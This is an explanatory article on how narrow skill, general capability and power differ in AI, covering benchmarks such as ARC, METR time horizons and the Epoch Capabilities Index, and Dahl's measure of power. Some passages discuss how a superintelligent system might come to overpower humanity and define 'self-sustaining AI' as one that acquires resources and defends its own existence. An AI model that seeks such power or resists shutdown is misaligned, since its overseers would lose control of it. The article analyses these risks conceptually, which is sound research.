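# Narrow skill, general capability and power: how they differ, how they are measured, and what follows for AI risk

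## What is the difference between narrow skill, general capability and power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as playing chess, translating or writing computer programs. Researchers usually judge these machines by setting them tasks and comparing their results with people's. These comparisons can show that a system does one thing well, or many things well, but they can't by themselves show that it could change what a government, a company or a crowd does. Much of the argument over the dangers of AI depends on that last ability.

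*Narrow skill* is performance on one task or a few related tasks, such as chess or translation. *General capability* is the ability to perform well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *Power* is the ability to bring about intended effects in the world, especially through the actions of other people and institutions. Writers on power often distinguish *power to*, the ability to achieve an outcome, from *power over*, the ability to get others to act as they otherwise would not. None of the three guarantees the others. A system with broad abilities may lose at chess to a program that can only play chess, and neither has the legal authority to sign a law.

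### A chess engine

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the match as an early case of superhuman performance on a single task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts a table of AI performance levels by Morris and colleagues. It classifies the free chess program Stockfish as a narrow system at the highest level, which is for systems that outperform every human.

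There is limited room for improvement in chess. On the Elo scale, the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) gives the highest human rating as 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3600. Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against it. But even a perfect chess machine could only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that no chess program could navigate to city hall, and that a self-driving car shown a chessboard could not respond with a legal move.

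Narrow skill usually adds to the power of whoever owns or uses the system. IBM got the publicity from Deep Blue's win, then declined a rematch and retired the machine. Deep Blue's strength at chess had no bearing on that decision. Similarly, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than the best scientists can. Biologists can do a good deal with its predictions, but AlphaFold itself cannot even order lab supplies.

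### A general model with no accounts, money or permissions

A large current AI model has general capability even when it runs on a single computer with no network connection. It can draft a contract, find the fault in a program, explain how vaccines work and plan an election campaign. Developers mostly compare such models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It is hard to tell general capability apart from skill at many separate tasks, and the line between "narrow" and "general" is not sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property and proposed five degrees of it, based on the breadth of tasks that a system masters.

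The isolated model has no outside resources, such as a bank account, an e-mail address or passwords, and no legal standing to sign the contract it has drafted. If nobody reads its output, nothing happens. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a server that holds a language model, standing in the desert without electricity. They argue that failure there would be an unfair test of intelligence, since people also fail at nearly everything on the floor of the deep sea. The case also shows how capability differs from power, because moving the server to the desert leaves the model unchanged but removes every effect it could have had.

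A running model has some influence even if only one person reads its output. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools, but may still have substantial influence if people or software act on its output. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call this arrangement a "mediated" environment, in which the system can affect the outside world only through human intermediaries.

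They also grade efficacy, a system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. The grade, from 0 to 5, combines how much control the system has with how consequential its environment is. A system that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. Complete control over a simulated world earns a 3, and so does slight control over physical objects. They offer the grades as rough heuristics, and the exact numbers should not be relied on. Their more useful observation is that the same model can have very different profiles depending on where it is deployed and which tools it has. One of their examples compares an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same model and reason in the same way about the same shares.

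Developers now routinely make such attachments by wrapping a model in software that supplies memory and tools and lets it continue from one step to the next. The result is an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment. An operator can raise or lower autonomy without changing the model.

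### An heir to high office

Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before his first birthday. Judges sat and officials issued orders in his name, and an army fought for his claim to France. He could not yet talk, and strictly speaking he had no power either, because power concerns *intended* effects and he had no intentions about France. The men on his council did have intentions, and they used his office to carry them out.

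A person can gain power without becoming more capable. Suppose an adult of ordinary abilities inherits the throne in a country where the monarch still governs. On her first morning she can dismiss a minister, pardon a prisoner or send troops to a border, although she would score no better on any test than she did the day before. She may rule badly, and she may eventually lose the throne because she lacks ability.

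She acquired a *position*, meaning whatever an agent can draw on outside its own mind: money, permissions, office, allies, tools and reputation. Much of hers consists of *authority*, which is power that rests on others accepting someone's right to decide. A stolen key is a tool, so it improves a thief's position, but it gives the thief no authority over the building. Authority is also more fragile than position, because it lasts only as long as enough people go along with it. In 1461, after years of weak rule and civil war, a rival took Henry VI's throne. Henry had the same claim by birth as before, but too few people with soldiers still accepted it.

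An operator who gives an AI agent a password gives it a permission, which improves its position. But having the password does not determine whether staff, customers or courts will treat the agent's decisions as binding.

People use power in three practical ways. They *organise people*, coordinating many individuals by dividing up the work, choosing who is in charge and making sure everyone turns up. They *use incentives*, changing what others stand to gain or lose through wages, bribes, fines or threats. And they *spread ideas*, changing what others believe or want. A ruling monarch can do all three, and most lasting institutions combine them. An army, for example, has a chain of command, pay and punishment, and a cause. None of the three strictly requires holding an office, though. A strike leader can organise workers without one, and a pamphleteer who owns very little can still spread ideas.

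These forms of power require different positions. Using incentives requires something to give or withhold, so a model without money or control over anything cannot pay or fine anyone. Organising requires channels to many people, and usually enough time and continuity to follow up. Influencing people through ideas requires only an audience. The isolated model with its single reader is therefore closest to having power through ideas, although it may not persuade that reader.

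### Two senses of "intelligence"

In everyday English, the word "intelligence" covers two things that are separate in these cases. One is a set of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, learning and remembering, which an IQ test samples. The other is success in achieving goals. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, and many of those from AI researchers are about goals. Legg and Hutter themselves define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

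The computer scientist John McCarthy tried to separate the mind's contribution to that success from the rest by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, records this definition and Sutton's concern that someone has to decide what counts as having a goal, and whether a thermostat has one, for example. Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand what it does. The same answer works for the word "intended" in the definition of power, so nobody has to settle first whether a machine has wishes.

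McCarthy's word "part" implies that there are other parts, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding focuses on these in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016/2024) and several related essays. He takes an achievement and asks what it required. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* considers humanity's advantage over lions, which a popular slogan credits to intelligence alone. Vinding answers that a competent head on a body without arms or legs would not escape from a lion. He argues that people gained their advantage because they also had upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain able to take in a culture, and because they used all these to build tools over many generations. He calls the brain a "necessary but, for virtually all of our purposes, insufficient" part of the set.

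His comparison with chimpanzees has the same structure. Early humans presumably had about the same potential as people today to learn mathematics and science, but they had no physics or machines because their culture could not yet teach such things. The large technological gap between humans and chimpanzees opened over thousands of years, because people used language, cooperated and improved on what earlier generations had made. If individual brains had been the whole explanation, the gap should have opened much sooner.

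Institutions such as the chip maker Intel can do things that none of their employees could do alone. In the book excerpt *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on how Intel designs microprocessors with large teams of people and computers. The faster chips go into the designers' computers, which can then run better simulations and do more of the work on the next chip. Vinding calls the company a "super goal achiever", but it also depends on the rest of the economy for its materials, energy and customers.

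If intelligence is defined as success in achieving goals, then anything that raises that success is arguably part of it, including hands, libraries, factories and colleagues. Counting only what happens inside one skull or one computer would be arbitrary. By this definition, a firm is more intelligent than anyone on its staff, and a monarch becomes more intelligent by taking the throne. "Intelligence" then means nearly the same as *power to*.

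Vinding is persuasive on the definition, but his examples tell us less about how much a large gain in cognitive ability would achieve with the tools that already exist. He suggests that global economic output is a better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide variety of goals. That is plausible when comparing a person today with a person in the Stone Age, but it is little help in comparing two people who live now and can buy the same laptop. Vinding was replying to a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, in which one speaker makes roughly this objection, arguing that tools amplify how far an agent can get by being more intelligent than its competitors. Vinding responds that the competitors have the tools too, and that a newcomer would have more technology to master before it could dominate. He also grants that differences in IQ matter in many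 contexts. Both sides therefore accept that cognitive ability matters but is not enough on its own. They disagree about how far it would let an agent gain control of the other things it needs.

### From a forecast of capability to a forecast of danger

The most dramatic forecasts about AI concern *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to establish the term, defined it in 2014 by cognitive performance, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note. An earlier definition of his, which Vinding quotes, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Of these, social skills are closest to power because organising and persuading people both draw on them, but even a superb negotiator needs someone to negotiate with and something to offer.

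A forecaster who predicts superintelligence by a certain year is predicting a capability. To conclude that such a system could overpower humanity, the forecaster also needs a premise about power. That premise might be that people will give the system a powerful position, that it could gain one itself, or that a system so capable would need very little power to begin with. Any of these may be true, but each needs its own evidence. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes during the argument from cognitive ability to success in achieving goals, the premise can be assumed without anyone noticing. Whether the well-known arguments for catastrophic risk make this mistake is disputed.

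For the same reason, Sienicki and Sienicki reject the idea that "more capable AI" leads to "greater danger" as an adequate summary. They list capability as one of several conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system, along with autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They add that the list is not a universal checklist and that meeting these conditions does not guarantee disaster.

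A medical example from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel shows how much the extra premise can matter. One AI system suggests diagnoses for a physician to review, while another administers treatment directly through medical devices. If both ran on the same model, a forecast of that model's capability would be the same for the two hospitals, but the risk to patients would clearly differ.

The power need not belong to the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, in which case the relevant premise is about what those people could already do and what the system adds. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a system of quite limited ability can have large consequences if enough people deploy it or if it occupies a critical place in a larger operation. Some harms don't require power in the sense of intended effects. A well-meaning user who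 follows a mistaken recommendation can do damage that neither the user nor the system was aiming at, and the missing premise is then about how far people rely on the output and whether anyone checks it.

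## How can general capability be told apart from skill at many separate tasks?

A system that passes a hundred different tests may have a hundred separate skills, or it may have a few broad abilities that would also let it pass a new test. The scores fit both explanations. If the system has only separate skills, we can't use its scores to predict much about how it would perform in situations outside the tests, which include most dealings with people and institutions.

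### An average over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they give an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that no agent can collect more than 1 in total. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) halves an environment's weight for every extra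 bit, so one environment with a ten-bit program counts as much as 1,024 environments with twenty-bit programs.

A chess engine gets a low score because it earns reward in only a tiny part of E. The formula has no separate term for generality, because an agent can only score well by doing well in nearly all the environments that matter to the score. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a gigantic table of correct responses, if anyone could build one, would score as highly as an agent that worked everything out for itself.

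Nobody can compute Υ, mainly because there is no general way to compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a given environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program and compare the results. Some of those programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all in advance. Researchers can find short programs, which give upper limits on K, but in general they cannot rule out a shorter one. Υ is also a sum of infinitely many terms, but if K were known, researchers could approximate the sum because complicated environments carry little weight.

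K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every K by at most a fixed number of bits. That shift hardly matters for very complex objects, but it matters a great deal in this sum because the simplest environments carry the most weight. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a usable test by fixing one small language, generating environments at random from it and averaging the rewards. Simple learning programs came out in roughly the expected order, though that ranking still depends on the language they chose.

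### Skill bought with data

The measure Υ does not adjust for what a system knew beforehand or how long it practised. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought this omission was the main mistake in how his field measured progress. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

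Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but at its core is a ratio, averaged over tasks and ways of training:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the parts of the solution that the system started with. *Experience* is the relevant information it gained while learning, and *generalisation difficulty* is how much the final test differs from the practice. Priors make the denominator large if the designers wrote the solution into the system, and generalisation difficulty brings the numerator close to zero if the system practised on the test questions.

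Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate his ratio exactly either. As a practical substitute, he offered a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as how to count and that objects persist.

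The ARC Prize Foundation now runs harder successors to the original test. ARC-AGI-2 still uses grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out even the goal. People can solve all of these games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

AI systems have largely caught up on both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private test in this year's competition. The best reached 91.25%, against 24.03% for last year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the results for commercial models depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The scores below come from ARC Prize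 for GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal for the other models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, but did badly at these simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the harness. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. A model that loses its reasoning after each move can hardly learn the rules of a game, so the low score was weak evidence of what the model could learn when it kept that reasoning.

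GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, so it already does better than ordinary people on experience within the task, one of the quantities Chollet's ratio divides by. The benchmark mostly doesn't measure priors, the knowledge a solver brings to the task. ARC's designers control what knowledge a puzzle requires but not what a solver already knows, and a large model brings a good part of everything people have written down. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% there with a model more than two thousand times as large, but the small model might still rank higher by Chollet's ratio.

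Frieder's system also shows that an AI system can acquire a skill without changing its model's parameters. As its agents learn a game in ARC-AGI-3, they test a guess about the rules with a few moves, then write the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. The system's efficiency at learning games therefore comes from the model together with its files and tools, and much of the engineering went into making these work together on cheap hardware.

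### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists faced the same question about people a century earlier. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that English schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every collection of mental tests. The *general factor*, or *g*, summarizes this pattern statistically and typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores.

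A small example shows where such percentages come from. Take three tests and suppose that each correlates with each of the others at 0.6:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each test is scaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.6, so the tests get equal weights and the component has a variance of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. This is 2.2/3, or 73%, of the total. The other two components have a variance of 0.4 each.

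That 73% overstates how much the tests have in common, because even three completely unrelated tests would give a first component with a third of the variance. A strict factor analysis, which models only what the tests share, would put that part at 60% in this example.

AI models that score well on one test strongly tend to score well on others. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores. Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) then studied 591 models on twelve tests that they had matched to categories from human intelligence research. They again found positive correlations throughout and a strong general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and for reading and writing. But in a study of 29 models and 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors fitted the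 data better than one. These factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, together explained a high proportion of the variance.

Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reported an intermediate result in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The first component is general capability. The second is high for models that do well as agents but relatively badly at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because he found this profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Some of the disagreement over the number of factors probably comes from which models each study sampled. A leaderboard that runs from tiny hobby models to very large ones will show a big first factor, because the strongest models outscore the weakest on nearly every test.

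A strong general factor can appear without a single underlying ability. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats a long-standing criticism of *g*: factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but many other causal explanations fit the same correlations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point against Spearman in 1916. Suppose there are fifteen small, independent abilities of equal importance. Five help with tests A and B, another five with A and C, and the last five with B and C. Each test then draws on ten abilities and shares five of them with each of the other tests. All the correlations are therefore 0.5, and the first component explains two thirds of the variance, even though no single ability helps with all three tests.

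A developer's resources are also a common cause of an AI model's scores on different benchmarks. A developer with more money can buy more computing power and data, hire more engineers and work on every well-known benchmark at once. Similarly, large, rich countries tend to win more Olympic medals in swimming, rowing and gymnastics. A factor analysis of the medal tables would find a strong general factor, even though few individual athletes could compete in all three sports. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor score, which at least partly fits this explanation. Many models on public leaderboards are also variants of the same few base models, so they are not independent cases. Ilić and Gignac left open whether they had measured something like intelligence or something more like achievement.

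An experiment could distinguish general capability from many separate skills better than more correlations could. If a developer trains a model further on only one subject, and the model's scores also rise in subjects that share no content with it, a common ability becomes more plausible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mention a more modest use of *g*, as shorthand for performance on a group of tests, without the claim that it causes anything. That is enough for comparing models, which is all that most trackers of AI progress need.

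### Two measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the shorthand into a scale. Few models take all the same tests, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI dealt with both problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by estimating the models and the benchmarks together:

$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

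C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α were 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty would score 73%, and one twenty points above it 88%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them.

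Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Within days, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra was at about the same level. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

The method assumes a single dimension, so its results are not evidence that one exists. It treats whatever makes a model unusual, including Burnham's "Claudiness", as error in the fit. A point on the index also has no meaning outside the scale, so nobody can say what a model at 174 can do for a hospital or a ministry that a model at 160 cannot.

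METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that people already understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time for the task and β says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is often misread. A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that the agent works for 27 hours, since the hours are a person's and the agent may finish much sooner. It doesn't mean reliable work at that length either. With β = 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of under seven hours.

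*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), finds that the best public models now have time horizons of up to about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks to keep measuring it. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 longer software tasks in the suite at the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

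The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, many of which are based on a few attempts or a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

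The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond thirty minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as the same size.

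METR's tasks come mostly from software, where a program can check the result. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

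Ramez Naam, the software engineer Vinding quotes on Intel, thinks the charts mislead for a related reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticising the extrapolation, so the ratios do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. They do suggest that tidy tasks with a clear finish are much easier for AI than ordinary company work, where much of what matters is unwritten. Negotiating with a supplier or calming a dispute would differ even more from METR's tasks.

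### What definitions of AGI count

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth, but people disagree about what would qualify. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that separates narrow from general systems on one axis and ranks their performance on the other. An "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper leaves the choice of tests for a benchmark to future work.

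*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this using ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the most widely used model of human cognitive abilities, and gives each a tenth of the total score. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual and auditory processing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and better mathematics could not make up for this because no ability can contribute more than a tenth of the total.

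Neither definition includes social influence, though both papers mention skills that help with it. Morris and colleagues list interpersonal intelligence among the things a future benchmark should cover, and Hendrycks and colleagues give a small part of the reasoning score to *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

Morris and colleagues make it a principle to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment, because deployment also depends on legal and social obstacles unrelated to what the system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Under both groups' definitions of AGI, an isolated model with no accounts, money or permissions could qualify.

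Other definitions are closer to definitions of power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss two of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and in a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months. This test measures an effect in the world, but it gives the system a position to start from, with $100,000 and an economy willing to trade with it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more broadly that every choice of definition expresses a view about which abilities matter. They find it odd, for example, that *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without giving a reason, since these are no harder to specify than mental ones.

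### Uneven ability

A single score hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, and in current models the mix is odd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Google, tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, or listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Its 544 questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants.

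On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family of questions. They were consistently right on an average of 85.8% of the families, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer exceeded the share with all answers right by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

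Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often AI fails at easy things in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, also selects questions that are hard for current models. Part of the drop from one try to several is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, and its errors are independent, it will be right on all four tries 89% of the time.

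Gaps of this kind can also close quickly. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was once advertised as a test on which ordinary people beat every model. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7%. The sentence on its site that placed Claude Fable, at 81.9%, behind the human average is now crossed out.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI abilities to remain uneven, even if particular gaps close. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. A system with a different architecture and history should fail at different tasks, and they see no reason to count its failures more heavily than ours. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning,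 a high IQ test score does not show that an AI has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in humans.

They go further and deny that general intelligence has any natural single scale, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in memory, while system B scores 60 in both. With equal weights, A scores higher overall, 65 to 60. If memory counts double, B scores higher, 60 to 57. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten equal weights are one reasonable choice among many, and another could rank the same models differently.

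This is compatible with the factor analyses, because a general factor describes differences *between* systems. If every model in a sample scored 30 points lower on vision, no correlation would change, and the general factor would be just as strong. Models can therefore be ranked consistently from worse to better while all sharing a profile of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. The ECI is a fair guide to which of two similar models is likely to do better on a new benchmark of the usual kind, but a poor guide to how either would compare with a person at a job that depends on one of the models' weak spots.

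Chilson and Schwitzgebel have good reason to say that every ranking uses arbitrary weights, but a ranking can be arbitrary in its details and still be useful. If one system beats another at nearly everything, almost any weights will put it first. The choice of weights matters most when each is better at some tasks, as with AI and people.

An agent's lowest scores may matter more than its average. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches its own mistakes has only a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. How much such errors limit an agent depends on whether it can check its work, and on whether a mistake means it has to try again or gets it detected.

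## How can power be defined precisely and measured?

A benchmark needs only a task and a way to score the answer. Measuring power is harder, mostly because a researcher also has to find out what other people would have done anyway.

### The difference an action makes

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic left at a junction where most of it goes straight on does have power over the drivers. Dahl therefore measured A's power over B as a difference between two probabilities:

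$$M = P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does } w) - P(\text{B does } x \mid \text{A does not do } w)$$

In one of Dahl's examples, a student called Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, so M is 0 for polite requests. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so M is 0.98. In another example, the US Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't, so M is 0.3.

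M can also be negative. Dahl's example is a father whose son goes swimming whenever he is asked to stay at home and mow the lawn. William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that the father can still influence his son, since if he expects this reaction he can get what he wants by ordering the opposite.

A number for A's power over B means little without a description of that power. Dahl wanted to know its *base*, which is roughly A's position (a teacher's right to fail a student, or a president's veto), the *means* by which A uses that base, such as a threat or a promise, and the *scope*, which is the range of things A can get B to do. Dahl's power over his student Jones, for example, covered holiday reading and perhaps little else.

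Measuring power also requires knowing the order of events. Dahl describes a company whose top officials comply at once with every new policy the president announces, but each policy actually came from the head of the sales department. An official who signs whatever an AI system drafts could look as powerful to outsiders as that president.

Dahl did not think anyone could combine all this into one scale. He could almost always get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power. Nor is persuading 49 undergraduates to support a bill equivalent to persuading 49 senators. We can use M to rank two actors only after deciding that their targets and the responses they seek are comparable, so on Dahl's account no single number can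 measure how powerful an AI system is.

### From voting records to randomised trials

Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used his vote as a sign of which side he had worked for. In essence, they compared how often the Senate passed the measures a senator voted for with how often it passed those he voted against.

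This procedure gives a perfect score to a senator who has no influence if he always guesses which side will win and votes with it. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. Any attempt to measure an AI system's influence by counting how often people do what it recommended would have the same problem, because a system that predicts people's choices well would score well without changing any of them.

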